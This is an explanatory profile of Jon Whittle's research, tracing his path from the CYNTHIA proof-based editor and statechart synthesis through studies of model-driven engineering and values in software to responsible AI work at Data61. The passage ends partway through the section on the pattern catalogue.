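# Jon Whittle: from automated proof and model-driven engineering to responsible AI at CSIRO's Data61

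## Early research: program proofs, NASA software and model-driven engineering in industry

Jon Whittle is a software engineering researcher whose later work concerns responsible AI, which means designing, building and running AI systems so that they meet stated ethical principles such as fairness, safety and accountability. From 27 July 2020 to 14 November 2025 he directed Data61, the data and digital research unit of the Commonwealth Scientific and Industrial Research Organisation (CSIRO), Australia's national science agency. He began in mathematical logic, moved to tools for designing software, and then spent several years studying why companies did or did not use them.

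He received a PhD in artificial intelligence from the University of Edinburgh in 1999. Monash University's *Monash recruits UK innovator to leadership role* describes him as a lead researcher at NASA for six years until 2005, and his papers from that time place him at the Ames Research Center in California. By September 2006 he was at George Mason University in Virginia, the affiliation he gives in Whittle and Jayaraman (2006), *Generating Hierarchical State Machines from Use Case Charts*. By October 2009 he was leading a project at Lancaster University in England, where he held the chair of software engineering and later headed the School of Computing and Communications. He became dean of information technology at Monash University in Melbourne in May 2017, then moved to Data61 and later to Melbourne Business School.

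### An editor built on proofs

Whittle's doctoral project was CYNTHIA, a program editor for students of Standard ML, a functional language. Programs in such languages consist of functions, many of which call themselves, and beginners find this recursion hard. *An Editor for Helping Novices to Learn Standard ML* (Whittle, Bundy and Lowe, 1997) describes three months of observing 30 beginners at Napier University in Edinburgh. Their most common mistakes were in syntax and in types, a type being the kind of data that a function takes or returns. The compiler reported type errors but gave little help in tracing them. Students also tended to write new programs by adapting old ones, and Whittle, Alan Bundy, Richard Boulton and Helen Lowe built CYNTHIA around that habit.

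It rested on an idea from logic called proofs-as-programs. In a constructive logic, a proof that something exists must give a way to build it. For example, a constructive proof that any two lists have a third list containing all their elements and no others includes a recipe for making that third list, which a computer can extract and run. In general, a constructive proof that something satisfies a specification also yields a program that satisfies it. The steps of the proof correspond to parts of the program, so mathematical induction in the proof becomes recursion in the program.

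Proving a full specification automatically while a student waits is usually too hard, so CYNTHIA used very weak specifications. They gave the types of a function's inputs and output, plus some facts about size that helped show the function would terminate. Infinitely many functions fit such a specification, and the student's edits picked out one. A finished program was guaranteed to be grammatical, to have consistent types, to be defined for every input and to terminate, but the student still had to make sure it did what the exercise asked.

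*An ML Editor Based on Proofs-as-Programs* (1999), by Whittle, Bundy and colleagues, gives the example of a two-line function for the length of a list. The first line, `length nil = 0`, says that an empty list has length zero. The second, `length (x::xs) = 1 + length xs`, says that a list with first item `x` and remainder `xs` is one longer than its remainder. To count the nodes of a tree instead, where a tree is either a leaf or a node with two subtrees, the student renames the function `count` and changes its input type from list to tree. CYNTHIA makes the type change in the proof by reducing the old proof to the sequence of rules used in it, replacing induction over lists with induction over trees, replaying the rules and extracting a new program. This program has one case for leaves and one for nodes, and a new recursive call for the second subtree appears in a menu. The student then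 makes two small edits so that the function returns 1 for a leaf and `1 + count xs + count ys` for a node.

The 1997 paper has an earlier version of the same exercise, which happens to show the limits of the guarantee. Its final function adds up the two subtrees without the extra 1, so it counts only the leaves. CYNTHIA reports no error because the function is well typed and terminates.

Errors appear when a proof step fails during the replay. If the student changes the output type of `length` from a number to a list of numbers, the steps that supplied `0` and `1 + length xs` as results fail, since neither expression is a list. CYNTHIA colours those two expressions until the student repairs them, but never shows the student the proof.

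CYNTHIA needed a further check to catch programs that run forever. The 1997 paper gives the example of a faulty function for the greatest common divisor of `x` and `y`, which returns `x` if the two are equal and otherwise calls itself with `x - y` and `y`. Given 2 and 3, it moves to −1 and 3, then to −4 and 3, and never stops. No procedure can decide for every program whether it will halt, so CYNTHIA accepted only the Walther recursive functions, a restricted class that can be checked mechanically for termination. The check assigns each piece of data a size (for a list, its length) and allows a recursive call only if some argument provably gets smaller.

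The sorting method quicksort passes the termination check. It sets aside the first item of a list, splits the rest into smaller and larger items, and sorts each part in the same way. CYNTHIA has already proved that splitting never lengthens a list, so each part is shorter than the original list. The editor blocks the faulty divisor function because no such proof exists for it. The restriction also excludes some programs that do terminate.

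Two classes at Napier, 40 postgraduates on a formal methods course and 29 computer science undergraduates, tried the editor. Whittle and colleagues report that students made fewer errors than with a text editor and compiler, and that they found and corrected the remaining errors faster, especially type errors. Students were also less likely to change code blindly after a failure. The study is reasonable evidence that CYNTHIA helped, but it provides almost no evidence of how much, because most of the analysis was informal and the 1999 paper lists trends without error counts.

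### From scenarios to statecharts at NASA

At Ames, Whittle still held that users should benefit from logic without having to learn it. He and Johann Schumann applied this principle to professional engineers, to help them move from describing what a system should do to designing it. Engineers often start from scenarios, which describe sequences of interactions between the parts of a system. In the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard set of software diagrams, they draw each scenario as a sequence diagram. Later they need a statechart for each component, which shows the states the component can be in, including states nested inside others, and the events that move it between them. In *Automatic Synthesis of UML Designs from Requirements in an Iterative Process*, Schumann and Whittle note that the UML tools of the day gave little help in getting from scenarios to statecharts, and cite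 an estimate that a bug costs 60 to 100 times more to fix late in a project than early. They had already published an algorithm that generates the statecharts from the scenarios, in *Generating statechart designs from scenarios* (2000).

Scenarios by themselves are too vague to combine. Schumann (2000), in *Automatic Debugging Support for UML Designs*, illustrates this with two sequence diagrams for an espresso machine, identical except that the customer inserts one coin in the first and two in the second. Coffee might cost one coin, which would make the second diagram wrong, or two, which would make the first wrong, and the diagrams don't show which is the case.

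The designer therefore begins by annotating some of the messages. For the coffee machine, the designer chooses a few state variables, such as whether the machine holds a coin and whether the customer has selected a drink, and attaches conditions to messages that involve them. "Insert coin" requires that the machine hold no coin, and leaves one in it. "Request selection" requires that the customer has not yet selected a drink. The algorithm works out the value of every variable before and after each message. It first puts a question mark wherever the conditions don't give a value, then fills the gaps by assuming that a value persists until a message changes it.

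A conflict is a mismatch between the values after one message and the values that the next message requires. In Schumann's example, the customer takes the coin back at the end, and the ready light comes on again as it did at the start. The values at those two moments are compatible, so the algorithm treats them as one state, which implies a loop. A second pass through the loop exposes a bug, because the first customer's selection is still on record at "Request selection", which requires that there be none. The program reports the variable, the messages on either side of the conflict and the matching states that led to it. The designer might then declare the loop impossible or alter the diagram. In the example, the designer adds a condition to "Release coin" so that it also clears the selection.

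The algorithm then converts each annotated diagram into a simple state machine for the component and merges states whose values match. For example, it merges the coffee machine's ready state at the end of the scenario with the one at the beginning. A second scenario, in which the customer asks for both sugar and sweetener, becomes a branch of the same chart wherever the two scenarios share a state.

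Finally, the algorithm adds hierarchy, because Schumann and Whittle thought that a flat chart became hard to read with more than about five states. Graaf re-implemented the method at Delft University of Technology, and in *UML Sequence Diagrams to UML Statechart Diagrams* describes this step as grouping states by a ranking of the variables. If the presence of a coin ranks first, every state in which the machine holds a coin goes inside one larger state.

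The algorithm produces a draft chart. Scenarios cover only part of a system's behaviour, so designers have to extend the chart by hand, which can break the original requirements. Schumann and Whittle also developed a backward version of the algorithm, which checks each scenario against the edited chart and proposes revisions where the two are inconsistent.

The coffee machine is a toy example, but Whittle (2002), in *Synthesizing UML Statecharts From Requirements Scenarios + Propositional Constraints*, mentioned case studies in progress on air traffic control software at Ames. A short paper on the results followed in 2003. In the fuller *From Scenarios to Code*, Whittle, Saboo and Kwan (2005) applied the algorithm to one component of an air traffic advisory system then in development at Ames. They generated state machines from the scenarios and passed them to commercial tools that produced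 code. According to Lancaster University's own repository entry, the paper was the first empirical validation of such techniques, and at least a dozen later papers reused the case. The study showed that the route from scenarios to code worked for one real component, but did not establish that it was better than design by hand.

Designers seldom state how their scenarios relate to one another, so synthesis algorithms have to infer the relationships. Whittle and Jayaraman turned to this weakness of the whole approach at George Mason.

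### How companies used model-driven engineering

Statechart synthesis is part of model-driven engineering (MDE), in which developers work from abstract models and generate some or all of the code from them. The Object Management Group (OMG), the industry body that issues the UML standard, renewed interest in MDE in 2001 with a specification called Model Driven Architecture. Years of debate about MDE followed. Some companies reported great success with it and others failed badly. The few surveys of practice each covered a single aspect, such as the use of UML.

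The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder, paid £134,025 for a broader study of model-driven engineering. According to Lancaster University's *EA-MDE* page, the project ran from 5 October 2009 to 31 May 2011, with Whittle as principal investigator, alongside Thomas Ormerod, Awais Rashid and Linden Ball. Whittle wrote up the results mainly with John Hutchinson and Mark Rouncefield. Rouncefield has a doctorate in sociology and studies how people work. That background is unusual for a study of programming tools and seems to have shaped this one.

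The best summary of Whittle's research on model-driven engineering (MDE) in industry is Whittle, Hutchinson and Rouncefield's *The State of Practice in Model-Driven Engineering* (2014). The team surveyed 450 practitioners online and interviewed 22 more from 17 companies in nine industrial sectors. Of the survey respondents, 36% were developers and 37% were project managers. Just over half came from companies with fewer than 100 people in software development, and 19% from companies with more than 1,000. They were split roughly equally between those only exploring MDE, those on their first MDE project and those who had used it for years. The interviews, mostly by telephone, lasted 45 to 60 minutes and produced more than 150,000 words of transcript.

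Code generation is the usual selling point of MDE. Earlier reports of its effect on productivity ranged from a loss of 27% to a gain of 800%. In the Lancaster data, most companies seemed to gain 20 to 30%, which Whittle and colleagues thought too little to justify adoption because the cost of training and reorganisation could easily offset it. They called code generation "a red herring". Savings in one department could also create costs in another. In one case, certifying code for government information systems became eight times as expensive because off-the-shelf generators produced inefficient code that was hard to read.

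Interviewees put more weight on architecture, the plan of how a system's parts fit together. All of them said MDE made an explicit architecture easier to define. At one company, developers generated the simple parts of a large system automatically and left the complex parts to experienced programmers. Over time they realised that this division was itself an architecture, which helped them understand their system better. A printer manufacturer adopted MDE when software was delaying each new generation of printers. Ten years later, it reported that software was no longer the bottleneck.

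Only two interviewees said they used Model Driven Architecture, the OMG's official approach. Most of the successful companies wrote small modelling languages for narrow domains, sometimes in as little as two weeks, and often used them alongside UML. Survey respondents named more than 40 modelling languages and more than 100 tools in regular use.

People's attitudes to model-driven engineering (MDE) depended largely on what they stood to gain or lose. Software architects tended to like it, since a code generator imposes their design decisions on the whole team. Star programmers, who owed their status to solving hard coding problems, saw MDE as a threat to that status. Hobbyists, who enjoyed trying new technologies, expected automation to limit their creativity. Middle managers were responsible for schedules and milestones, and had little reason to take a risk. Some architects made their models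 more complicated than necessary because their managers took a simple model as a sign of shallow thinking.

Management orders to adopt model-driven engineering usually failed without developers' support. One company required its staff to use a commercial tool that did not fit the way they worked, so they hacked it, tampered with the code it generated and bypassed it when necessary. The efforts that lasted began with small teams that found something worth automating, and spread from there. But many of these had problems when management tried to extend them to the whole organisation.

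The findings on training are less clear. One company had to retrain hundreds of programmers and found that many could not adapt to abstract thinking. Others said very few had this difficulty, and one figure was 3%, which Whittle and colleagues treat as unscientific. They were more confident about university courses. These usually start from requirements and refine them step by step into code, whereas developers in companies learned MDE more easily by starting from code they already had and working upwards. Developers also needed skill in abstraction and in writing compilers, which universities tend to teach in separate courses.

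*Model-Driven Engineering Practices in Industry* (Hutchinson, Rouncefield and Whittle, 2011) presented case studies of three companies, and a longer article with the same main title (Hutchinson, Whittle and Rouncefield, 2014) presented four. Three of the four companies reported real success with MDE. They described it as a matter of managing organisational change, which meant introducing MDE gradually, making the organisation's commitment visible, fitting the new methods into existing processes and keeping a clear business aim.

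The team advertised the questionnaire on software engineering mailing lists and the OMG's website, asking for people with industrial experience of MDE. Such a sample can show that MDE was used in banking, car making and printing, but not what share of companies used it, so the survey does not support the 2014 paper's claim that MDE use is "widespread". The productivity figures are self-reported, and most interviewees were positive about MDE.

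Enthusiasts had reason to exaggerate the gains from code generation, so their modest figures are fairly credible. But they also had a motive to blame failures on managers and stubborn colleagues rather than the technology, which would inflate the apparent importance of social factors. When Hutchinson, Whittle and colleagues presented the first results in *Empirical Assessment of MDE in Industry* (2011), they advised readers to interpret the lessons with care.

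A follow-up study examined a rival explanation, that the tools were bad. In *A taxonomy of tool-related issues affecting the adoption of model-driven engineering*, Whittle, Hutchinson and colleagues (2015; in print 2017) returned to 19 of the earlier interviews and added 20 new ones from two companies. Håkan Burden and Rogardt Heldal, based in Gothenburg, joined the Lancaster team. They loosely classified the problems that practitioners had with their tools, taking into account the organisations in which they used them. They found fault with the tools but argued that adoption problems are as likely to be social and organisational as technical. The 2014 paper had already criticised existing approaches for making developers and organisations adapt to the method, when the method should fit the people.

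The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, gave Whittle a Wolfson Research Merit Award, which Monash University says recognised his contributions to software engineering research. In 2015, he and Lukman Ab Rahim published a survey of approaches for verifying model transformations, the programs that turn one model into another or into code. A fault in such a program can spread to everything that developers generate with it. The survey won the ten-year award for the most influential regular paper at MODELS 2025, a conference on model-driven engineering.

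## Community technology at Lancaster and human values research at Monash

Five months after the study of MDE ended, having found that social factors mattered as much as technical ones, Whittle began a larger project on technology for social problems. He was principal investigator of "Citizens Transforming Society: Tools for Change", known as Catalyst, which ran at Lancaster from 1 November 2011 to 30 April 2015. Lancaster University's *Citizens Transforming Society* describes a £1.9 million project and lists £1,549,569 from the EPSRC, which fits the British research councils' usual practice of paying 80% of a project's full cost. The project's larger partners included the Manchester Digital Development Agency, the digital arts organisation FutureEverything, the RSA and Community Matters. About 90 community organisations eventually joined the network.

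### Designing with community groups

Catalyst ran 12 projects, each a partnership between academics and a community group. The partners agreed on a social problem and research questions, designed a digital prototype, tried it with real users and decided together whether to continue. Smaller projects, called "launchpads", tested an idea or extended an earlier one. Larger ones, called "sprints", lasted six to nine months and had three or four full-time researchers from different disciplines.

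The timetable was tight for this kind of work. Participatory design, in which a system's future users help design it, can take many months. Agile development is faster, because programmers release rough versions every few weeks and revise them, but it relies on a single customer to decide what to build next, which a sprint didn't have. The team combined the two in its own method, Speedplay (Whittle, Ferrario and Simm, 2020, in *Community-University Research*). A sprint spent its first 10 to 12 weeks on the people and their problem, then moved through design to building, with a new version every two or three weeks. Throughout, the team looked for ways to keep the prototype going after the funding ended.

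The first sprint, Patchworks, brought academics together with homeless people and a charity that supported them. The group had to choose between two devices. One was a handheld microbe detector, which homeless people could use to show politicians how unhealthy their accommodation was. The other was a printer that gave people without internet access their appointments and other information when they swiped a card or bracelet. Service users and the junior researchers preferred the detector, although it might have led landlords to label some tenants as trouble or close the buildings. The charity and the university preferred the printer, which was easier to make and immediately useful, and they got their way. Some of the volunteers and service users then stopped coming.

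Another sprint made five prototypes on Tiree, a Scottish island with a community wind turbine, to help residents see how the weather affected their energy supply. A launchpad named Local Trade built an app that tracked people's spending and showed how much of it went to local traders, and this became Barter. Barter grew out of Catalyst, but Lancaster University's *Professor Jon Whittle* lists it under a grant led by Paul Coulton, with Whittle as one of three researchers, so it was not Whittle's own project. The follow-on grant brought the university about £200,000. The funder's rules barred payments to partners, so the social enterprise that had been an equal partner from the start received nothing.

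### Clasp

In the second sprint, Access ASD, the team looked for ways technology could help autistic adults with social anxiety. Lancaster University's partners included Lancashire County Council, National Health Service occupational therapists and the National Autistic Society. The team worked with around fifty autistic adults, carers and relatives. A core group of five pairs tried each new version and commented on it.

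Many autistic people calm themselves with repeated movements, such as squeezing an object or pulling at a bracelet. Clasp combined a stress ball, linked to a smartphone by Bluetooth, with a social network for peer support. Users set a squeezing threshold and chose what should happen when they reached it, such as sending a message to a friend. According to Lancaster University's *A history of Clasp*, the phone also stored the time and place each time they reached the threshold. Users could look back for the situations that caused anxiety and see whether changing their habits helped.

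The choice of Clasp nearly broke up the partnership. The county council had an internal mandate to reach more autistic adults, and wanted an information portal to attract people it did not yet know about. The core group of autistic adults preferred Clasp, and the junior researchers chose it. A senior academic left soon afterwards. The council's representative considered leaving too, but stayed and supported Clasp. Whittle and his co-authors use this episode to challenge the talk of "democracy" in writing on participatory design, which tends to overlook what happens when a choice cannot satisfy everyone.

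Simm and Ferrario's *Prototyping Clasp* describes a three-week trial in which six people used Clasp. The main lesson was that "everybody is unique". Some people wanted a wearable device, others preferred a phone cover, and some relatives worried about dependence on technology. Users also wanted to own their data and decide who saw it.

These findings led to Snap, a crocheted wristband that recorded each time its wearer stretched it. *Anxiety and Autism*, by Simm, Ferrario and colleagues including Whittle, describes workshops with 13 people, followed by another three-week trial in which five wore the band. The data stayed on the device until the wearer agreed to share it. But a wearer could stretch the band by accident while putting on a jumper, and the record could not separate anxiety from idle play. One participant suggested a button because nobody would click it by mistake. Each trial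 had only five or six users and no comparison group, so neither could show that the devices reduced anxiety. The trials gave better evidence of what autistic adults wanted from such a device, which is what the team had mainly set out to learn.

*Community-University Research*, subtitled "A Warts and All Account", is unusually frank about the rest of Catalyst. The project managers could typically give a sprint only 10 to 20% of their time, so the researchers often managed themselves. Some sociologists joined the development teams to examine the assumptions behind new technology, but they ended up criticising every proposal without offering alternatives, and the paper says the combination "simply did not work". Junior researchers went from working with homeless people to working with autistic adults within two years, with little training, and participants often relied on them as counsellors.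 The original budget covered community staff's expenses but not their time, a mistake that Catalyst corrected by paying them as researchers. The paper also concedes that Catalyst produced no new hardware, programming language or algorithm. These admissions are believable because they reflect badly on the people making them, but all three writers worked for the university, and the council or the homeless participants might have described the same disputes differently.

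One of their conclusions, which shaped Whittle's next decade of work, was that the partners in a sprint needed different things but often shared values. Academics needed publications, for example, while a charity needed something to show its funders. Arguments about needs went nowhere, and where partners didn't share values, such as a wish to improve society, people drifted away or left. The authors recommend that partners write down their shared values at the start and return to them before big decisions, which Catalyst itself did inconsistently.

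### From values to requirements

The team had found words for this halfway through Patchworks. Ferrario, Simm and colleagues recall in *Values-First SE* that the usual language of innovation, with its emphasis on competitiveness, novelty and excellence, felt wrong for a project on homelessness, so the team turned to the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. They printed his map of human values as a poster and used it to write a mission statement based on respect, trust, empowerment and mutual understanding.

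Schwartz's classification has 58 values in ten categories: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Creativity, for example, belongs to self-direction, and equality to universalism. The categories are arranged in a circle, where neighbours tend to go together and opposites tend to conflict, so a person who values personal ambition highly is less likely to value helping others highly. Schwartz drew on surveys in 68 countries and held that all cultures recognise these values, though each person or society ranks them differently. The classification is morally neutral, so wealth counts as a value just as much as social justice does.

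Whittle, Ferrario, Simm and the Monash researcher Waqar Hussain based a general argument about software on the Lancaster experience in *A Case for Human Values in Software Engineering* (2019; in print 2021). Whittle had already addressed practitioners on the subject in 2019 in "Is Your Software Valueless?", which appeared in the same magazine, *IEEE Software*.

Whittle and colleagues argue that software engineers have well-tested ways to specify, build and check for security or performance, and agile methods that help them focus on business value, but nothing comparable for values such as equality or a sense of belonging. Researchers in human-computer interaction had studied values in design since the late 1980s, but their methods came from social science, and nobody had translated them into techniques that programmers use. Whittle and colleagues think this gap does real damage. Their examples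 include Volkswagen's emissions software, which contradicted the company's professed value of "responsible thinking", and the automatic pricing of airline tickets as people fled Hurricane Irma in 2017. Hussain, Mougouei and Whittle (2018) reported in an earlier Monash talk, *Integrating Social Values into Software Design Patterns*, that the fare on one route, Miami to Phoenix, rose from $547 to more than $3,000.

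The airlines may not have foreseen what their pricing systems would do in a hurricane, and a method that made them think about compassion beforehand might have helped. But Volkswagen's engineers deliberately designed software to deceive, and a better way of recording values probably wouldn't have stopped them.

The article's main technique is the values portrait, a structured description of what a value means in a particular project. The people involved choose the values that matter to them, using Schwartz's list as a prompt, and put them in their own words. They then refine each value until they can derive requirements from it.

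In the worked example, Clasp, users said of the future device that "it won't embarrass me". The team classed this under conservation, the side of Schwartz's circle that contains security, conformity and tradition. The statement reflected their fear of revealing their anxiety on social media, though they did want to share information about it safely. The team therefore required that users have full control over who saw their posts, and that third parties have no access to their data without explicit consent. It then rejected the well-known social networks and chose Diaspora, which spreads its data across independently run servers and lets people use an invented name.

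Whittle and colleagues also wrote values into the requirements as reasons. One requirement for Clasp reads, "The system shall allow users to view and modify data collected." The team added that this supported the user's sense of control when reacting to stress, so a programmer who later thought of dropping the feature would know what it was for. The researchers also gave one member of the development team the role of "critical friend", who objects when a design decision threatens an agreed value. In some cases, the team changed its decision as a result.

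The most natural objection to this work is that values are too vague for engineering. Whittle and colleagues accept that values are abstract, and doubt that anyone could or should define each one once and for all. They argue that a project needs only a local definition, which the portrait supplies. The Clasp example supports this fairly well, since "it won't embarrass me" led to a specific choice of network. But the users had been quite clear about what they feared, and good interviews about privacy might have led to the same choice without Schwartz's theory.

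Values also conflict. In Patchworks, the developers wanted novelty and the charity wanted a new website. The paper argues that software does not have to satisfy every value by itself, and that a team can look for help elsewhere. The Patchworks team put the charity in touch with a local web developer and carried on with its own device. That was a sensible solution to an easy conflict, but it would not have helped with the choice between the microbe detector and the printer. The team could build only one, and some of the homeless participants did not get the one they wanted.

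The team acknowledges that the evidence for the method is thin and calls the work exploratory. The Lancaster projects were all with not-for-profit groups, and the team picked settings where people already had clear ideas about their values. The method might be much harder to use at a bank or a games company.

### Monash and the values laboratory

As dean at Monash, Whittle could pursue the subject on a larger scale. Monash University's *OVIS Lab* dates the faculty's group on "operationalising values in software" to 2018. Operationalising a value means turning it into something engineers can specify and check. Whittle led the group, and Hussain, Harsha Perera, Arif Nurwidyantoro, Rifat Ara Shams and Gillian Oliver did much of its research.

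As part of the group's work, Perera and others mapped the European Union's data protection law onto Schwartz's values, and Shams led studies of what women farmers in Bangladesh wanted from agricultural apps. Monash and Oxfam had a longer partnership there on a related subject. Monash University's *Projects* describes work on "values debt", named by analogy with the technical debt that programmers build up when they take shortcuts. Values debt builds up when developers leave human values out of a system or implement them badly, which makes people less likely to accept the system.

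Whittle's work as dean had a similar direction. In 2019, Monash launched its Data Futures Institute for research on data science and AI across disciplines. The faculty and the Australian Federal Police also set up a laboratory whose work includes AI tools for detecting child abuse material. Whittle and Tevfik Bultan chaired the programme of the 2019 International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE), the leading conference in the field. *The CEO Magazine* gave Whittle one of its awards for executives the same year.

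### How much software research addresses values

*A Case for Human Values* asserts that software engineering neglects most values. The Monash group tested this claim on the field's publications in a paper for ICSE 2020, *A Study on the Prevalence of Human Values in Software Engineering Publications* (Perera, Mougouei and colleagues, 2019). They classified 1,350 papers from 2015 to 2018, taken from two leading conferences, ICSE and ESEC/FSE, and two leading journals.

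Seven raters began with a pilot of 49 papers, and the approach nearly failed because they could connect almost any paper to a value such as helpfulness or wisdom. A paper on testing helps testers, for example, and all research adds to knowledge. For the main study, they therefore counted a paper only if its main contribution was to define, refine, measure, deliver or validate a value in software. A paper on helpfulness, for instance, had to offer a way of encouraging people to help each other. Two randomly assigned raters judged each paper from its title, abstract and keywords. If they disagreed, they discussed it, and if they still disagreed, a third rater joined them but did not force a decision.

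The raters found 216 papers, or 16%, directly relevant to a human value. They judged 82% not relevant and could not agree on the other 2%. Security was the largest category, with 80 papers, or 41% of the relevant papers they could categorize. Benevolence followed with 20% and universalism with 16%. No papers fell under tradition, stimulation or hedonism. Among the individual values, "helpful" had the most papers, with 38, ahead of privacy and protecting the environment, while 35 of the 58 values had none.

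Classification of this kind is subjective, so Perera and colleagues used an established scheme to keep their own opinions out of the categories, included a rater from outside software engineering, and published their data. They also measured agreement between raters with Fleiss' kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Kappa was 0.92 for whether a paper was relevant, 0.87 for its category and 0.79 for the specific value.

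The group calculated those figures after the raters had discussed their disagreements, so they show that seven colleagues could reach a consensus but give little evidence that another seven would reach the same one. Even after discussion, the raters settled on a specific value for only 115 of the 216 relevant papers. Schwartz's scheme also didn't quite match the raters' view of privacy. He puts it under self-direction, but the raters, most of them software engineers, tended to put it under security. If they had followed his scheme throughout, the security category would have had 55 papers instead of 80.

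The 16% figure depends heavily on the definition of relevance. Under the pilot's loose definition, nearly every paper would have counted. It also isn't obvious what share would be healthy, since a paper on finding bugs can make software safer without being about safety. The uneven spread across values is stronger evidence for the group's case. Researchers gave a great deal of attention to security and almost none to most of Schwartz's list, although some of the neglected values, such as "mature love", may have little to do with most software.

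Research papers are also a poor guide to what companies do. *Human Values in Software Engineering: Contrasting Case Studies of Practice* (Hussain, Perera and colleagues, 2020), presented at ESEC/FSE (2021), compared case studies from industry and collected practitioners' recommendations for building values in from the beginning instead of reacting to complaints. For *Towards a Human Values Dashboard for Software Development* (2021), Nurwidyantoro, Shahin and colleagues separately interviewed practitioners and showed them all 58 values. The practitioners agreed that values mattered and said their teams already considered some of them, but these were the familiar ones, such as privacy and security. They were puzzled by the relevance of others, such as pleasure. The imbalance in the research literature seems to exist in practice too.

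Few researchers had studied human values in software engineering for long. *Operationalizing Human Values in Software Engineering* (Shahin, Nurwidyantoro and colleagues, 2021), a survey that Whittle wrote with the Monash software engineer John Grundy and others, found 51 relevant studies from 78 institutions. Seventy-one of the institutions had contributed only one study, and no author had written more than two.

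Values remained hard to measure. Whittle told the podcast AI Australia that even an inaccurate measure of values could show whether a system was getting better or worse. That is true only if the measure's errors stay roughly constant, which is hard to achieve because human values depend so much on context. *Applying Human Values Theory to Software Engineering Practice* (Ferrario and Winter, 2023) still listed eliciting values systematically, and measuring and tracking them over time, as unsolved problems.

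Schwartz's classification is also limited by its neutrality. It can help a team see that users want privacy and managers want wealth, but it doesn't help them decide which should take priority. Whittle and colleagues themselves distinguished values from ethics, which they define as the moral expectations that a society has agreed on. At Data61, Whittle instead worked from ethical principles for AI.

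## Responsible AI research at Data61

When Whittle joined Data61 in July 2020, Australia already had eight voluntary ethics principles for AI, which the government had published in 2019. Under these principles, AI systems should benefit people and the environment, respect human-centred values, treat people fairly, protect privacy and security, and work reliably and safely. They should also be transparent and explainable, people should be able to challenge their decisions, and identifiable people should be accountable for the results. Data61 had also published a report on AI ethics in 2019, *Artificial Intelligence: Australia's Ethics Framework*. Three of its eight authors, Emma Schleiger, Cathy Robinson and Stefan Hajkowicz, later wrote a paper with Whittle.

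An engineer who reads that a system should be fair still doesn't know what to build. The book chapter *AI and Ethics* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2021), with Whittle as the last of five authors, addresses this problem. Governments, companies and research bodies had already issued nearly a hundred sets of principles. Researchers had also developed algorithms that protect privacy or reduce bias, but these cover only the few principles that can be defined mathematically, and they have little connection to how teams design software. The chapter also identifies research on human values in software, including the Lancaster and Monash work, as a basis for further work. The Data61 team kept that research's aim of giving engineers requirements they can check, but mostly replaced Schwartz's values with the government's principles.

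AI brought a new difficulty because developers can't specify in advance every side effect they want to avoid when a system works out for itself how to reach a goal. Zhu and colleagues linked this to the value alignment problem, the problem of ensuring that a system optimising an objective produces what people want in all respects. They concluded that no single safeguard could guarantee a good result, so developers should combine several and keep monitoring the system after its release.

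The chapter also distinguishes trustworthiness, which is how well a system actually meets the principles, from trust, which is a person's estimate of the probability that the system will behave as that person prefers. That estimate can be too low or too high. The chapter's example is a Data61 project that predicted crop yields from satellite images and farmers' data. The team used federated learning, in which each participant trains a model on a local server and shares only the model updates, which a coordinator combines into one model. Farmers found this hard to follow but accepted it because they trusted the research team and knew that their data never left the local server.

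Zhu and colleagues found gaps when they compared the project with the principles. The team had set broad goals for wellbeing, without measures. Farmers could withdraw and have their data deleted, but the model already trained on that data did not change immediately. Zhu and colleagues were assessing their own project retrospectively, so the comparison illustrates their framework but doesn't test it.

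### Interviews with CSIRO's developers

Between February and April 2021, the team interviewed 21 CSIRO scientists and engineers who worked with AI. *Software Engineering for Responsible AI* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) concentrated on how the interviewees developed systems, and *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues, 2021) covered the principles one by one. *Towards Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Lu and colleagues, 2022) added findings on design and deployment. The papers appear to share one set of interviews, so they don't independently confirm one another.

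Ten of the interviewees worked mainly in computer science, six in health and biosecurity, and five on land and water. The team recruited them by email and recommendation, and stopped when it judged that further interviews would add no new perspectives. Each interviewee received a summary of the eight principles beforehand. Three interviewers, with backgrounds in machine learning, software engineering and ethics, asked interviewees which three or four principles mattered most in their work, how they had dealt with each one and what tools would help. The median interview lasted 37 minutes.

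Reliability and safety came up in 19 of the 21 interviews, transparency and explainability in 18, and privacy and security in 17. Fairness came up in 10, contestability in 8 and human-centred values in only 3. This resembles the Monash group's finding that software researchers wrote about security and ignored most other values. But the interviewers had asked which principles were most relevant, so the counts reflect what people thought of first, and a low count doesn't prove neglect. One interviewee said that values in a project are "often implicit".

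The gaps between principles and practice are clearer in what interviewees described doing. They tended to assess ethical risks only once in a project, which Lu and colleagues considered inadequate for systems that keep learning. They also stated ethical aims too vaguely to check. On a project to forecast grass yields, for example, environmental benefit was part of the general purpose, but nobody had written it down as a requirement. When two principles conflicted, developers usually decided by themselves to follow one and override the other, although Lu and colleagues thought the people affected should decide. Interviewees also wanted to keep checking systems after release but had little guidance on how.

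Some problems were outside the developers' control. Sanderson and colleagues report that one client agreed on the criteria for a system's recommendations, then ignored the recommendations and used other criteria. Interviewees disagreed about who was responsible in such cases. One thought the creators of a technology were as responsible for its effects as the people who decide how to use it. Another said that whether a system still worked in ten years was "not under our control".

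A few interviewees questioned the principles themselves. One argued that people need explanations only until they know how risky a system is. Another had worked with Indigenous groups on a system that the team deliberately biased towards the groups' knowledge and views, which is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of fairness as equal treatment.

All 21 worked for one research agency, and most focused on building models. Their jobs may therefore explain why they paid little attention to the design of whole systems, and the finding might not hold for engineers at a bank or a car maker. Lu and colleagues nevertheless believed the study applied to most teams that develop AI systems. Sanderson and colleagues claimed only that it could be relevant to many of them, which the evidence supports better.

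### The pattern catalogue

Sanderson and colleagues suggested giving developers "design notes" for each principle. Lu and colleagues proposed patterns, which became the team's main approach. A pattern is a reusable, documented solution to a recurring problem in design or governance. The idea had more than one source, since Whittle had already given a talk at Monash on building social values into design patterns, and Zhu and Xu had studied patterns for privacy.

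*Towards a Roadmap on Software Engineering for Responsible AI* (2022) set out a plan covering governance, development processes and system design. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) added detail to this plan in *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue*. They searched for solutions published up to 31 July 2022 in academic papers and in "grey" literature (documents from companies, governments and other organisations). They excluded anything that discussed only high-level principles or only algorithms. This left 205 academic items and 69 grey ones. They grouped the grey material by organisation, so 13 tools from Microsoft counted as one item. When several papers used the same solution, such as federated learning to protect privacy, the team wrote it up as a pattern.

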